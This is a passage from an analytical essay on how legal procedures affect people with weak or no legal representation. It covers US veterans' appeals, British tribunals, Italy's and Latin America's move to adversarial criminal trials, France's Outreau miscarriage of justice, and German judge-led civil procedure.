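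The Court also relied on success rates in appeals within the agency. Veterans with no representative won 15.2% of the time, those with representatives from the main veterans' organisations about 16% to 17%, and those with an attorney or agent 18.3%. These differences are small, as one would expect if the agency did most of an advocate's work. But nobody had assigned representatives at random. The few lawyers who took cases for almost nothing may have chosen strong ones, or difficult ones that other representatives could not handle.

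The trial judge had found that the agency lacked the resources to investigate thoroughly and did not look for independent testimony linking an illness to military service. The free representatives had heavy caseloads and typically submitted one or two handwritten pages. She was most concerned about complex claims, such as those of veterans exposed to radiation in atomic tests. The Supreme Court answered that claims about radiation or the herbicide Agent Orange made up only about 3 in 1,000, and that a procedure only has to be fair in typical cases. That is a reasonable way to judge the whole system, but it left the radiation survivors who had sued without a practical way to hire a lawyer. Congress abolished the $10 limit on lawyers' fees in 1988.

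### Representatives before British tribunals

British tribunals hear appeals about benefits, immigration and other official decisions, and their members often question the claimant themselves. In 1989 Hazel Genn and Yvette Genn published a government-commissioned study of four kinds of tribunal. They read files, interviewed people and watched hearings, then used statistics to separate the effect of representation from other influences on the result. In *Representation at Tribunals*, Mullen (1990) reports their main conclusion, that specialist representation makes success more likely, and calls it "virtually unassailable".

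Mullen's verdict now looks too confident. Greiner and Pattanayak's objection to studies of this kind applies here too, because statistics can adjust only for recorded differences. Genn and Genn also concluded that representation makes decisions more accurate. When a peer asked whether the government agreed, the Lord Chancellor replied that his department had found no significant evidence of inaccurate decisions (Hansard 1993), and a higher success rate cannot settle that disagreement.

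Simple comparisons can badly exaggerate the effect of representation. In British social security appeals in 1986, claimants with a representative at the hearing won 47.8% of the time, and those without won 18.9% (Hansard, 1987). But in most of the hearings without a representative, the claimant was also absent.

| Who came to the hearing | Hearings | Claimants who won |
|---|---|---|
| A representative | 27,282 | 47.8% |
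| The claimant, without a representative | 41,539 | 32% |
| Neither | 57,017 | about 9% |

The last percentage is calculated from the published totals. Among cases in which someone attended, the gap in success rates between represented and unrepresented claimants falls from 29 percentage points to 16, and some of the remaining gap may still reflect differences between the claimants. Hansard's *Single payments appeals* (1991) shows that in appeals about one-off payments, claimants who attended alone did slightly better in each of three years than those who attended with a representative, although fewer than 11% of either group won.

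Attendance matters because a panel can only question someone who is there. The Nuffield Foundation's *Tribunal decision making* reports that tribunals allowed 46% of appeals about one disability benefit after an oral hearing, but 17% when they decided on the papers alone. People with stronger cases may be more likely to ask for a hearing, so questioning may not account for the whole difference.

More recently, claimants with representatives won 63% of social security appeals in 2012–13, compared with 47% for all claimants, according to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021) by the legal reform group JUSTICE. JUSTICE also describes a survey that asked advisers what made the most difference. Supporting evidence from a health or social care professional came first, while having an adviser at the hearing scored 67% and having a lawyer there scored 17%. Advisers may overrate their own work,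 but the ranking suggests that much of a representative's value lies in knowing which medical facts the legal test requires and getting a doctor to write them down. A tribunal could do some of that by adjourning and writing to the doctor itself.

British lawyers call a tribunal's duty to help people present their cases its enabling role. Palmer and Wrixon report a speech in which Mr Justice Blake, a senior tribunal judge, argued that expert tribunals must guide the direction of cases, given the growing caseload of the Administrative Court, which reviews official decisions. Slaw's *Active Adjudication and Impartiality* (2014) quotes the view of Lorne Sossin, a Canadian law dean, that more active tribunal members may reduce the effect of inequalities in representation, power and resources.

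This help can also protect claimants from their own representatives. Guidance from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2009) warns tribunals about representatives who do more harm than good because they are unprepared, don't know the field or are friends who can't handle the case. A panel that asks its own questions can still get the facts from the claimant.

### Time, money and lawyers

The most serious practical objection to these hearings is that the judge has too little time to do three jobs. A judge with 500 hearings a year can spend only a few hours on each, including reading the file and writing the decision. The judge also isn't paid for following up by telephone when a clinic ignores two letters. How a claimant's hearing goes also depends on the judge, as Carpenter found when interviewing unemployment judges. Dubin cites Social Security judges who discouraged representatives from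 developing the record further, and others who pressed claimants to go ahead without a lawyer.

Providing lawyers for the nearly 296,000 claimants who had no attorney at their hearings in the 2018 financial year would have cost almost $300 million, even at an assumed $1,000 each. The government might then send its own lawyers to oppose them, as the Supreme Court warned in *Walters*. Decisions would probably take longer, as they did in the unemployment-appeals trial. Dubin quotes the administrative law scholar Jerry Mashaw's observation that active adjudicators have been found necessary in virtually all systems of mass justice. This is strong evidence that using them is practical, but much weaker evidence that they decide cases accurately.

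An agency can combine active judges with lawyers, because the judge's duty to develop the record applies even when the claimant has a representative. It could pay for lawyers only in complex claims, such as those of the radiation survivors. It could also make the judge's inquiry less dependent on memory. Before turning to the vocational expert, the judge could read out the list of ailments and ask the claimant what is missing. Claimants can usually answer that question, even if they would never think to object to a lawyer's hypothetical question.

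## Countries that moved to adversarial criminal trials: Italy and Latin America

American benefit agencies have relied on judges who investigate, but Italy and most of Latin America have taken criminal investigations away from judges and required the parties to present their evidence at an oral trial. These reforms are the closest thing to an experiment on whole legal systems, although a country that rewrites its criminal procedure usually changes many other things too.

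Italy's new code took effect across the country in October 1989, so researchers cannot compare reformed courts with Italian courts still using the old code. The Italian case mainly shows how judges responded to rules they disliked. Chile, Colombia and Mexico introduced their reforms in stages, so researchers can compare places that had switched with places that had not yet done so.

### Two files in Italy

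Under Italy's 1930 code, an investigating judge or a prosecutor questioned witnesses in private and compiled a case file. The trial judge read the file before the trial and led the questioning. At the trial, witnesses often did little more than confirm what the file contained.

The new code abolished the investigating judge, as several other European countries have done, and put the prosecutor in charge of the investigation. A judge intervenes during the investigation only to authorise measures such as wiretaps and detention. Another judge then decides whether the evidence justifies a trial. If it does, the papers go into two files. The prosecutor's file holds the whole investigation, and the defence can read it. The trial judge's file holds little except evidence that cannot be obtained again, such as the record of a search or a first autopsy. Witnesses must testify again at trial, where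 the parties examine and cross-examine them.

The trial judge therefore starts without the investigator's theory of the case, but also knows too little to spot what is missing. The judge may still ask questions and, when absolutely necessary, order further evidence, which gives a badly defended person some protection. The prosecutor also has a duty to look for evidence in the suspect's favour. Defence lawyers may investigate too, which mainly helps clients who can pay for it.

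### How the investigation file came back

Suppose a shopkeeper tells the police that a neighbour robbed him, then says at the trial that it was somebody else. Under the new code as first written, the prosecutor could use the earlier statement to cast doubt on the shopkeeper's testimony, but the judge could not treat it as proof of the neighbour's guilt. The judge might therefore have to acquit the neighbour despite knowing about the accusation.

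Many Italian judges thought this absurd. They had learned that a court's job was to find the truth, and the code now required them to disregard evidence that might reveal it. They also worried about Mafia trials, where a witness may change his story because somebody has threatened him. In 1992, the year the Mafia murdered the magistrates Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino, the Constitutional Court struck down several of the restrictions. It reasoned that the main purpose of a criminal trial is to find the truth, so courts should be able to use evidence gathered before trial. Police officers could now testify about what witnesses had told them. Trial judges could use statements by co-defendants who refused to answer questions in court, and could treat a witness's earlier, contradictory statement as proof.

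Parliament tightened the rules in 1997, and the Court loosened them in 1998. Parliament then amended the constitution, and since 1999 Article 111 has required criminal courts to establish evidence through confrontation between the parties. A court may not convict someone on the statements of a person who has freely chosen to avoid questioning by the defence. The law can make exceptions when the defendant consents, when the evidence cannot be repeated, or when someone has unlawfully interfered with the witness. The shopkeeper's first statement could therefore count against the neighbour if the prosecutor showed that the neighbour's friends had threatened the shopkeeper.

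A rule that excludes untested statements can help a defendant whose lawyer is unskilled. Such a lawyer may gain little from cross-examining the shopkeeper, but needs no great skill to have the shopkeeper's earlier statement excluded. The rule's effect on accuracy is less clear, because it excludes both true and false statements, and nobody knows how many there are of each.

### Why the shortcuts mattered

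An oral trial takes far more court time than reading a file, so the Italian code's drafters expected most cases to end in a quicker way. A defendant can ask for an abbreviated trial, in which the judge decides mainly on the prosecutor's file and cuts the sentence by a third after a conviction. The defence and prosecution can also agree on a sentence up to a third shorter than usual. For a minor offence, a judge can impose a reduced fine by written order, and the defendant has fifteen days to object.

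A defendant who chooses an abbreviated trial gets something like the pre-1989 procedure, except that the file now comes from the prosecutor and police. Defendants need good advice to choose well, because they have to weigh a guaranteed sentence reduction against the chance that a witness would do badly in court.

Many defendants had a strong reason to refuse the discount. For most of the time the code has been in force, the time limit on a prosecution kept running until the last appeal, so the prosecution might expire if a lawyer could prolong the case. Each refusal added a full trial to the courts' workload, and the resulting delays made waiting more attractive. This favoured defendants who could afford years of litigation, much as delay favours Galanter's repeat players in civil cases.

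### The 2026 referendum on judges' and prosecutors' careers

Italian judges and prosecutors still belong to one profession. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), they take the same entrance examination, train together and answer to the same governing council. Defence lawyers are outside this profession and may reasonably wonder whether a judge can be neutral when the prosecutor is a colleague.

Giorgia Meloni's government proposed to separate the two careers, split the council in two and create a new disciplinary court. Supporters said separation would prevent conflicts of interest, while opponents feared it would expose prosecutors to political pressure, according to JURIST's *Italy dispatch* (2026). Euronews' *Meloni admits defeat as Italians reject judicial reform in major referendum* (2026) reports that Parliament approved the change in October 2025, but without the two-thirds majority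 that would have avoided a popular vote. In March 2026 voters rejected it by 53.75% to 46.25%, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The results of the confirmatory Constitutional Referendum on Justice*.

The broadcaster DW reports that only a small minority of magistrates switch between judging and prosecuting. That weakens the case for reform, although colleagues can influence each other without swapping jobs. A shared profession might even help badly defended people if prosecutors who train alongside judges take more seriously their duty to look for exonerating evidence. The Swiss experiment, in which students imagined themselves as examining judges or prosecutors, suggests that job titles alone make only a small difference.

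### The written procedure in Latin America

Máximo Langer, a legal scholar who interviewed 62 people involved in the Latin American reforms, describes the old codes in *Revolution in Latin American Criminal Procedure* (2007). Under those codes, the police and an investigating judge compiled a written file, which they kept secret from the defendant and his lawyer for at least part of the investigation. The defendant had no right to be present while they gathered evidence, and with few exceptions he had to wait in jail. In many places, the same judge then decided the verdict, based largely on the file.

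The Argentine law professor Julio Maier argued that the same judge could not both investigate a suspect zealously and protect the suspect's rights, because doing either job well would mean neglecting the other. He also thought that verdicts based on a written file were unreliable, and that secrecy prevented the accused from mounting a defence.

Defendants in Mexico lacked even a nominally neutral investigator. According to *Fabricated justice* (Magaloni and Salmón, 2026), prosecutors led the investigation, certified their own evidence and often presided over hearings while a secretary took notes. The judge did not have to attend. Courts accepted confessions even when the defendant showed signs of violence, and defence lawyers had little room to challenge the case file.

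A better result after the reform would therefore show only that the new procedure improved on a secretive one dominated by police and prosecutors. Adversarial procedure might still be no better than an inquisitorial procedure in which an independent judge investigates openly and the defence can respond.

### How the reform spread

Maier drafted a new code for Argentina in 1986, shortly after military rule ended. The Argentine Congress did not pass it, but it became the basis of a model code for the region and of a new code for Guatemala in 1992. Maier's former assistant Alberto Binder then travelled from country to country, helping to write laws and lobbying for them. The United States Agency for International Development (USAID) had been funding courts in the region without knowing whether the money achieved anything. USAID liked the proposal partly because it came from Latin Americans,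 so nobody could accuse the agency of imposing American law.

Fourteen countries had new codes by 2006. Langer found that the reformers won over politicians of the left and right by promising fairer treatment of suspects, more efficient courts and less corruption. As more countries adopted new codes, the others did not want to be left behind. He adds that the old system's problems had many possible solutions, and that it is unclear whether a new code was the best one.

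The reformers called the new procedure "accusatorial", by which they meant mainly that trials would be oral and public and that different people would investigate and judge. They cared less about who questioned the witnesses. One of Maier's two main sources was the German code, under which judges lead the questioning. Later reformers borrowed more from English-speaking countries. Chile's drafters adopted cross-examination, and the United States Department of Justice helped write Colombia's code. A defence lawyer's skill in questioning therefore matters more in these later systems than in the German one.

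| | Chile | Colombia | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main legal change | New code in 2000 | New code in 2004 | Constitutional amendment in 2008, national code in 2014 |
| Introduction | Region by region from 2000 to 2005, with Santiago last | By judicial district from 2005 to 2008 | By judicial district or type of crime, with a deadline in 2016 |
| Oral trial | Three judges who did not supervise the investigation | One judge who did not supervise the investigation | A different judge from the one who supervised the investigation |
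| Public defenders | A new national service with its own lawyers and private lawyers under contract | A national service that relies heavily on lawyers under contract | Federal and state services |

Mexico's constitution also requires that public defenders earn at least as much as prosecutors. This should help the service recruit capable lawyers, but salaries are only part of what a defence costs. A prosecutor can send police officers to find a witness, while a defender on the same salary may have nobody to send and too many cases to go in person.

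### Torture in Mexico

The best measurements of what a reform changed come from surveys of Mexican prisoners. Magaloni and Rodriguez (2020), in *Institutionalized Police Brutality*, used a 2016 survey in which 58,127 prisoners described their arrest and interrogation. In the states they could compare, 56% of prisoners arrested before the reform reported torture such as suffocation or electric shocks, compared with 38% of those arrested after it.

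This drop overstates the effect of the reform, because torture had already been declining for several years. So Magaloni and Rodriguez compared changes across districts that switched at different times. For example, if torture fell by 15 percentage points in a district that had switched and by 10 in one that had not, they would attribute the 5-point difference to the reform. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that torture would have followed the same trend in both districts without the reform.

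The reform cut reports of torture by an estimated 4 to 6 percentage points, beatings by 6 to 8 and threats by 5 to 7. Checks that assumed the reform had begun two, three or four years early showed no significant effect. The reform started on 65 different dates, which also makes a coincidence less likely.

However, the survey covers only people in prison, and the new judges must release suspects whom the police have detained unlawfully. If the judges free some torture victims, reports of torture among prisoners will fall even if the police torture as many suspects as before. But interviews with police officers suggest that their behaviour did change, because they expected judges to free suspects if the police broke the rules.

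The reform reduced abuse less in cases that the law classes as organised crime. In these cases, the authorities may hold a suspect without charge for 40 days and can extend this by another 40. The suspects who most need a lawyer may therefore wait longest for the protection of a hearing.

Magaloni and Salmón repeated the analysis with a 2021 survey of about 60,000 prisoners. They also looked at who attended the trial, what evidence the prosecution used and which crimes led to convictions.

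| Outcome | Before the reform | Estimated effect of the reform | Does it measure accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner reports torture | 58% | Down 8.5 points | Indirectly, since forced confessions may be false |
| Judge present at the trial | 41% | Up 33 points | No |
| Defence lawyer present | 58% | Up 13 points | No |
| Drugs or weapons used as evidence | 17% | Up 3 points | Only if we know whether the evidence was genuine |
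| Conviction for drug trafficking | 22% | Up 2 points | No, because the number of guilty defendants is unknown |
| Conviction for homicide | 35% | No clear change | No, for the same reason |

The estimated fall in torture may be too large. When Magaloni and Salmón moved the start of the reform back by 24 months as a check, they found that torture had already fallen by 4 points before the reform began. Some of the later fall may therefore continue an earlier trend. The rise in judges' attendance is much too large for an earlier trend to explain, and is probably the clearest improvement in the data. Most prisoners tried before the reform said no judge had been present at their trial.

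### From forced confessions to planted evidence

Magaloni and Salmón think police and prosecutors replaced some forced confessions with planted drugs and weapons. The survey alone cannot prove this, because genuine physical evidence would also become more common if courts stopped accepting forced confessions and the police responded by investigating properly.

Their fieldwork makes the darker explanation more convincing. One of them spent eighteen months in the Mexico City prosecutors' office, read 116 case files and watched 32 bookings of suspects, many of which involved planted evidence. Prosecutors certified the planted objects and rewrote the story of the arrest so that a judge would accept it. One officer said, "Before, we pressured the person. Now we pressure the paperwork." Sometimes the police paid a false victim to report a robbery.

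The statistical analysis leaves out Mexico City because the city introduced the reform by type of crime. The fieldwork therefore shows how officials fabricate cases in the capital, while the figures show a small rise in this kind of evidence elsewhere. The same thing could plausibly have happened in both places, but we cannot determine from the survey how much of the rise came from fabrication.

A prosecutor told the researchers that most of the people the police framed were guilty of something. Even if this were true, a conviction for carrying drugs that the police planted would still be false. An innocent man framed for a robbery might also serve the sentence while the real robber went free. Magaloni and Salmón attribute the framing to public pressure to punish criminals, stricter judges and police who lack the means to investigate. An adversarial trial leaves the defence to expose the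 deception, which might take a security video or a witness to the arrest. A poor defendant's lawyer may lack the time or money to find either.

Investigations also still centre on the written file, and prosecutors read from it aloud at the hearings. These hearings let the defence address a judge, but they do not necessarily test the evidence.

### Crime, arrests and time in jail

Zorro Medina, Acosta and Mejía (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of the U.S. Adversarial Model in Latin American Crime*, report that crime rose dramatically in the region after the reforms. The timing alone does not show that the new codes caused the increase. Langer notes that crime had been rising since the 1980s and that public concern about it helped the reformers win support. A fair test would again compare places that switched at different times.

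Magaloni and Rodriguez cite research finding that arrests fell in Colombia and Venezuela after the reforms, and that unlawful police killings increased in Venezuela. Police officers in Mexico said that one arrest could now take ten hours of paperwork, so they let minor offenders go. Crime could therefore rise even if courts judged each case more accurately, because fewer offenders would reach a court.

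Time in jail before a verdict and the length of cases matter to unequal advocacy because a defendant in jail finds it harder to gather evidence and may accept a bad offer to get out sooner. Maier wanted courts to jail people before trial only if they might flee or tamper with evidence, which would have reduced this pressure. In the 2016 Mexican survey, 29% of prisoners were still awaiting a verdict, but one figure is not enough to tell whether the reform had shortened the wait. These are not measures of accuracy either, since a court can reach the wrong answer quickly, or release an innocent person before trial and convict him later.

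### What the reforms did for defendants with weak lawyers

Under the old written procedure, the file had usually settled the case before a defence lawyer could influence it. The gap between good and bad lawyers may therefore have been small, but only because even an excellent one could do little. In Mexico, this reliance on the file gave the prosecutor a large advantage over every defendant.

The reforms gave badly defended people some protections that require little skill from their lawyers. A judge has to review the arrest in person, and a court may not use a confession that a suspect made without a lawyer present. But the reforms also gave defence lawyers new opportunities, such as challenging the evidence at an early hearing and cross-examining the police, and a good lawyer can do much more with these than a poor one. Defendants with weak lawyers may well be better off than before but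 further behind those with strong lawyers.

Negotiated pleas are likely to widen this gap. The new codes reward defendants who give up a full trial, partly because the courts lacked the capacity to try everyone. Maier's draft allowed negotiated pleas only for minor offences, but later codes went further. In Chile, a defendant who accepts the facts in the prosecutor's file can have a judge decide the case from that file, and most convictions now come from shorter procedures rather than oral trials. Colombia's code offered up to half off the sentence to defendants who accepted the charges at the first hearing. Langer argues that countries adapt American plea bargaining to their own systems. German judges developed negotiated judgments within an inquisitorial system.

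A defendant who receives such an offer needs to know how strong the evidence is and what sentence he would probably get after a trial. A good lawyer can tell him, and may get a better offer by showing she is ready to go to trial. An overworked lawyer may read only the police report before advising him to accept. If the police planted the drugs, his plea ends the case before anyone questions the officer who claims to have found them.

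None of the Mexican estimates compares defendants who had strong lawyers with those who had weak ones. A survey of prisoners is poorly suited to this comparison, because people whose lawyers won their cases are not in prison. Court records that include acquittals and dropped cases might work better. Where a court assigns public defenders by rota, researchers could test whether the gap in results between the best and worst defenders grew as each district switched to the new procedure.

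## The Outreau case and the power of the French investigating judge

France kept the investigating judge when Italy gave the job to prosecutors. Just over a decade later, French courts jailed a dozen innocent people over child abuse in Outreau, a small town beside Boulogne-sur-Mer. A parliamentary inquiry obtained the whole case file and questioned 221 people, including the judge. Its report, the Assemblée nationale's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête* (2006), shows in unusual detail how an official with a duty to both sides can go wrong.

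### The judge's powers and the checks on them

In a serious case, a French prosecutor asks an investigating judge to look into particular facts. The judge questions suspects and witnesses, directs the police and appoints experts, then either drops the case or sends it to trial. The law requires the judge to look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt. Investigating judges could once also jail suspects before trial, but a 2000 law gave that decision to a separate detention judge. The table shows who could restrain the investigating judge during the Outreau case.

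| Who | What they could do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor | Request further inquiries and appeal against the judge's orders | Often worked closely with the judge |
| Detention judge | Refuse to jail a suspect | Relied on the written file and had no say in how the judge investigated |
| Investigating chamber, part of the court of appeal | Hear appeals against both judges | Its president could block some appeals, and lawyers could make only brief remarks in private |
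| Defence lawyer | Read the file, request inquiries and appeal against refusals | Depended on the judge to carry out the inquiries |

### From real abuse to an imaginary network

In December 2000, social workers reported that the sons of Thierry Delay and Myriam Badaoui had described sexual abuse by their parents. The abuse was real. The boys also spoke of other adults, and in February 2001 the case went to Fabrice Burgaud, who had left the judges' training school the previous September. Delay denied everything. Badaoui confessed, then accused many other people, including her taxi driver and the woman who sold her bread. Two neighbours, Aurélie Grenon and David Delplanque, also confessed and backed up her accusations.

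Burgaud came to believe in a paedophile ring that sold films of the abuse and had links to Belgium. The police never found the films or the camera. The supposed leader, Daniel Legrand, was a metalworker on a modest wage who had spent the night before his arrest in his car.

Seventeen people stood trial in Saint-Omer in 2004. Another suspect, François Mourmand, had died in jail two years earlier. During the trial, two of the guilty defendants withdrew their accusations and the prosecution case collapsed, but the court still convicted ten people and acquitted seven. Delay, Badaoui, Grenon and Delplanque received sentences of between four and twenty years and did not appeal. The other six appealed, and a court in Paris acquitted them all on 1 December 2005.

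Thirteen of the seventeen defendants went free. Twelve of them had spent a combined total of nearly 26 years in jail. Each was held for between 16 and 39 months, according to The Irish Times' *Judge defends his role in 'judicial disaster' of paedophilia case*.

### The judge's own mistakes

Burgaud often put the answer he expected into the question. In October 2001, Delplanque told him he had never seen Legrand or another suspect, Alain Marécaux. Burgaud asked whether he was afraid of them, whether they had threatened him and whether he was quite certain about Marécaux. Delplanque then said that Marécaux had taken part. When Burgaud told him the investigation showed that Legrand and his son had also taken part, Delplanque said he remembered them too. Badaoui had already complained in a letter that the more she told the truth, the more the judge wanted her to lie.

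The written record could hide such questions. The judge dictated it to a clerk, who signed it as accurate. Éric Dupond-Moretti, a defence lawyer in the case who later became justice minister, told the inquiry that in twenty years he had never heard a clerk contradict a judge about what someone had said.

Burgaud also brought suspects face to face with Badaoui, Grenon and Delplanque together. The three answered in the same order each time, so Grenon and Delplanque could follow Badaoui's lead. When she said that one suspect always wore a tracksuit, Grenon said he often did, and Delplanque agreed. Burgaud then asked the suspect how three people in separate jails could have given matching accounts. Several defence lawyers asked for separate confrontations, but Burgaud refused. Separate sessions would have meant nearly fifty confrontations and a longer investigation.

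Burgaud also handled identification badly. A police captain testified that the judge had told him to show the children photographs only of suspects, without the usual pictures of unconnected people. Any face a child pointed to would therefore be a suspect's.

Some contradictions came to light, but Burgaud found ways to explain them. Legrand had a large cyst on his face until an operation in October 1998. His lawyer asked the three accusers whether they remembered anything unusual about his face in 1998 or 1999, and none did. Five months later, Burgaud suggested to Badaoui that Legrand had abused the children in 1996 and then not again until after the operation. She agreed, although she had never given those dates before.

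The clearest warning came from Legrand's son, also called Daniel. In January 2002 he wrote to Burgaud that Delay had murdered a little girl from Belgium. Burgaud read the letter to Badaoui, who confirmed the story and described the girl's clothes. Searches found no body, and the younger Legrand soon admitted that he had made the story up. He hoped to get out of jail, as Grenon had after confessing, and to show that Badaoui would confirm anything. Burgaud responded by moving the murder into a separate case, which made it harder for the defence to use this evidence against Badaoui.

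These mistakes resemble the effects that an early theory had on judges and investigators in the experiments. But Burgaud's theory also shaped the evidence, because witnesses who wanted to please him learned from his questions what to say.

### Neutral experts who added to the error

The courts commissioned 84 psychiatric and psychological reports. One psychologist examined sixteen children and found them all credible. She also chaired an association that received money from the local authority, which was a party to the case. Even a sound assessment of trauma could not have shown which adults were responsible.

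Another psychologist found traits of a sexual abuser in most of the suspects, while the psychiatrists found them in none. The psychologist did not find these traits in Grenon, who was guilty. The psychologist later acknowledged that sexual abusers have no standard personality. In their final documents, the prosecutor and the judges cited the psychologist's findings against three of the suspects but left out the psychiatrists' opinion.

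Court-appointed experts avoid the bias of working for one side, but the Assemblée nationale's inquiry shows how much their value depends on whether someone can challenge them. Burgaud rejected every defence request for a second psychiatric or psychological opinion, and the investigating chamber rejected every appeal it heard on the matter.

### Why nobody stopped the investigation

Burgaud told the inquiry that nobody had said he was on the wrong track. This was true of the prosecutor and the investigating chamber, but others had warned him. Defence lawyers questioned the group confrontations, as did a detention judge who had once been an investigating judge but had no power to change Burgaud's methods. A police commander, François-Xavier Masson, warned him about continuing to arrest everyone the accusers named.

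The prosecutor, Gérald Lesigne, held much the same theory as Burgaud. In June 2001 he told his superiors that the trade in films was an established fact, though the file contained no proof of it. He never appealed against any of Burgaud's orders during the investigation. His office disagreed with Burgaud about a suspect only once, when one of his deputies opposed jailing Karine Duchochois. The detention judge refused to jail her, and she was the only one of the thirteen who never went to jail.

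A new investigating judge, Cyril Lacombe, took over in September 2002. The day after he officially started, he refused requests for separate confrontations and better photographs. In March 2003, a week after the prosecutor signed his final submission, Lacombe issued a 93-page order sending the case to trial. It repeated the prosecutor's text almost word for word, including a typing error. Both documents accused one man of raping his son before the boy was born. Lacombe said he had reused the text because he agreed with it. The judge who presided over the Paris appeal estimated that investigating judges copy the prosecutor in 95% of cases.

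The investigating chamber corrected the mistake about the boy but sent the defendants to trial. One of them, the taxi driver Pierre Martel, stood trial even though he had an alibi for the only precise date in the accusations against him. His lawyer had to ask for someone to check it, and the police confirmed that Martel had spent the day at a golf competition.

These reviewers were formally separate from Burgaud, but most of what they knew came from his file, so agreement among them added little to the evidence. A reviewer who listened to a recording of Delplanque's interview might have noticed how the accusation arose, whereas a summary of the interview would show only that another witness had named the same man.

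### Reforms since Outreau

The justice ministry's inspectors found no fault or error by Burgaud, according to *Question écrite n° 100299* by Raoult, a member of parliament who suspected them of protecting a colleague. The judges' disciplinary council later reprimanded Burgaud, INA's *Justice Burgaud is not sanctioned by the Superior Judicial Council* reports. The members of the parliamentary inquiry also looked for causes beyond Burgaud's conduct. They agreed unanimously on 80 proposals, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Bilan de session 2005/2006*. They wanted to keep investigating judges but have them make important decisions in panels.

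Parliament passed a narrower reform on 5 March 2007, which made investigations a little more like trials. *Le phénomène Outreau*, a study of the inquiry's hearings, contrasts the transcribed speech of the investigation with the open argument of the trial. The new law required officials to record the questioning of suspects in the most serious cases. Suspects with several accusers could ask to face each one separately, and a judge could no longer refuse just because a group confrontation was planned. The defence could also propose questions for court-appointed experts and respond to the prosecutor's final submission.

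The same law grouped investigating judges in larger courts and provided for three-judge panels from 2010. The panels needed more judges, and at the time of the inquiry 74 courts had only one investigating judge. Parliament postponed the panels several times and abandoned them in 2016. A judge can still share a difficult case with a colleague, an arrangement Burgaud had declined.

In 2009, a committee under Philippe Léger, a retired senior judge, proposed abolishing the office of investigating judge. Prosecutors would run every investigation, and a different judge would authorise intrusive measures and protect the suspect's rights. President Nicolas Sarkozy supported abolition, but his government dropped the plan.

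Opponents objected that French prosecutors belong to a hierarchy under the justice minister, whereas nobody can order an investigating judge to drop a case. This independence matters most when the suspect is a politician, and investigating judges have pursued senior members of French governments. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2010 that French prosecutors were not independent enough to rule on a suspect's detention. Outreau illustrates the investigating judge's independence poorly, however, since Burgaud's clerk thought Burgaud lacked the confidence to stand up to Lesigne.

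The share of French criminal investigations involving an investigating judge fell from about 7% in 2000 to 4% in 2010 and has stayed small, although the most serious crimes still require one. Prosecutors and police handle other cases. West Germany abolished the post at the end of 1974, Portugal in 1987 and Switzerland in 2011. Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands and Greece have kept some form of it, but Belgian examining judges investigate only about 5% of cases and Dutch ones about 2%.

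### Too much power or too little defence?

One explanation for Outreau is that a single inexperienced judge had too much power. Burgaud chose the questions, the experts and the photographs, and then judged whether the results were convincing. A colleague working beside him might have objected to the first group confrontation. But Lacombe, the investigating chamber and the prosecutor, Lesigne, could all have reconsidered the case, and mostly accepted the same theory. Giving the investigation to the prosecutor would have left it with someone at least as sure of the ring as Burgaud was, although Lesigne eventually asked to drop the main charges against one defendant, Odile Marécaux.

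The other explanation, that the defence had too few rights, fits the record better. Defence lawyers asked for separate confrontations, fairer photographs and second opinions, and they found the cyst and the golf competition. They had the right to ask for most of what the case needed but could not insist on it. The two explanations overlap, because the judge's most damaging power was to refuse these requests.

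The case also shows that a procedure can limit the influence of advocacy without becoming more accurate. Thierry Dausque faced his three accusers without a lawyer, while Alain Marécaux had one who filed detailed requests. The court in Saint-Omer convicted both men, though they were innocent. Stronger defence rights would have helped Marécaux's lawyer but would have done little for Dausque unless he had a lawyer to use them. A rule that every suspect automatically faces each accuser separately would have protected both.

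The inquiry chose Outreau because it had gone wrong, so the case cannot show how often investigating judges make such mistakes, or whether they make more than prosecutors do. The inquiry's chairman guessed that about 2,000 of the 20,000 people then awaiting trial in French jails would turn out to be innocent. To learn anything about investigating judges from that estimate, we would need the figure for similar cases without one. Adversarial courts have made the same kind of error. In the 1980s, courts in Kern County, California, convicted dozens of people of belonging to child-abuse rings, and later overturned most of the convictions. The defendants had lawyers who could cross-examine, but, as at Outreau, repeated, leading questions had shaped the children's accounts long before the trial.

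## German courts: judge-led civil trials and negotiated criminal judgments

West Germany abolished its investigating judges in the 1970s, but German trial judges still lead the questioning in both civil and criminal cases. The best-known argument that a judge can make up for a weak lawyer is based on German civil courts. In criminal courts, that protection can weaken when judges are short of time and judgments are negotiated.

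### Langbein's argument for the German civil judge

In *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure* (1985), the American legal historian John Langbein argued that American courts leave fact-gathering to the people with the strongest motives to distort the facts. He also thought the adversarial method assumes that opposing lawyers are evenly matched but does little to ensure it. He conceded that a bad lawyer can hurt a client in Germany too, but said the judge limits the damage by gathering evidence for both sides.

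A German civil case begins with detailed written claims and replies, in which each party names its witnesses and supplies its documents. The judge works out which disputed facts matter, questions the witnesses and dictates a summary of their testimony. The lawyers usually add few questions, partly because a long examination might imply that the judge had questioned the witness badly. The court normally chooses any expert, and the parties can challenge the expert's report.

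The case can also continue over several hearings instead of leading to one trial. Derecho Mercantil España (2012), a Spanish law blog, quotes Langbein's remark that in such a system "there is scant occasion for stage fright". A lawyer surprised by a witness can prepare an answer for the next hearing, so quick thinking in court matters less.

Langbein stressed that German lawyers are still adversaries, who suggest lines of inquiry and argue about the law and what the evidence proves. He argued that the career structure keeps judges diligent, since senior judges review their work before promoting them. This partly addresses Dewatripont and Tirole's worry about neutral investigators.

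### The duty to give hints

Section 139 of the Code of Civil Procedure requires the judge to discuss the facts and the law with the parties, and to get them to fill gaps in their accounts, name their evidence and make suitable applications. Before deciding the case on a point that a party has overlooked, the judge must mention it and allow a reply. Judges may also tell each party the weak points of its case in a preliminary assessment, according to the Foundation of the International Association of Defense Counsel's *Survey of International Litigation Procedures*.

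Once the tenant mentioned her broken boiler, a German judge could help her by pointing out that she had not said when the landlord learned of the fault or how she would prove it. Many American judges would hesitate to go that far, but a German judge who fails to mention such a gap risks reversal on appeal.

The parties still supply the facts. A German civil judge cannot rely on a fact that neither party has asserted or hear a witness whom neither has named. If the tenant never mentions the caretaker, the court will not call him. The judge can order the landlord to produce the repair log only if one of the parties has referred to it, and the code provides no American-style discovery through which the tenant could find out that it exists. The judge can therefore make up for the tenant's lack of legal knowledge better than for her lack of information.

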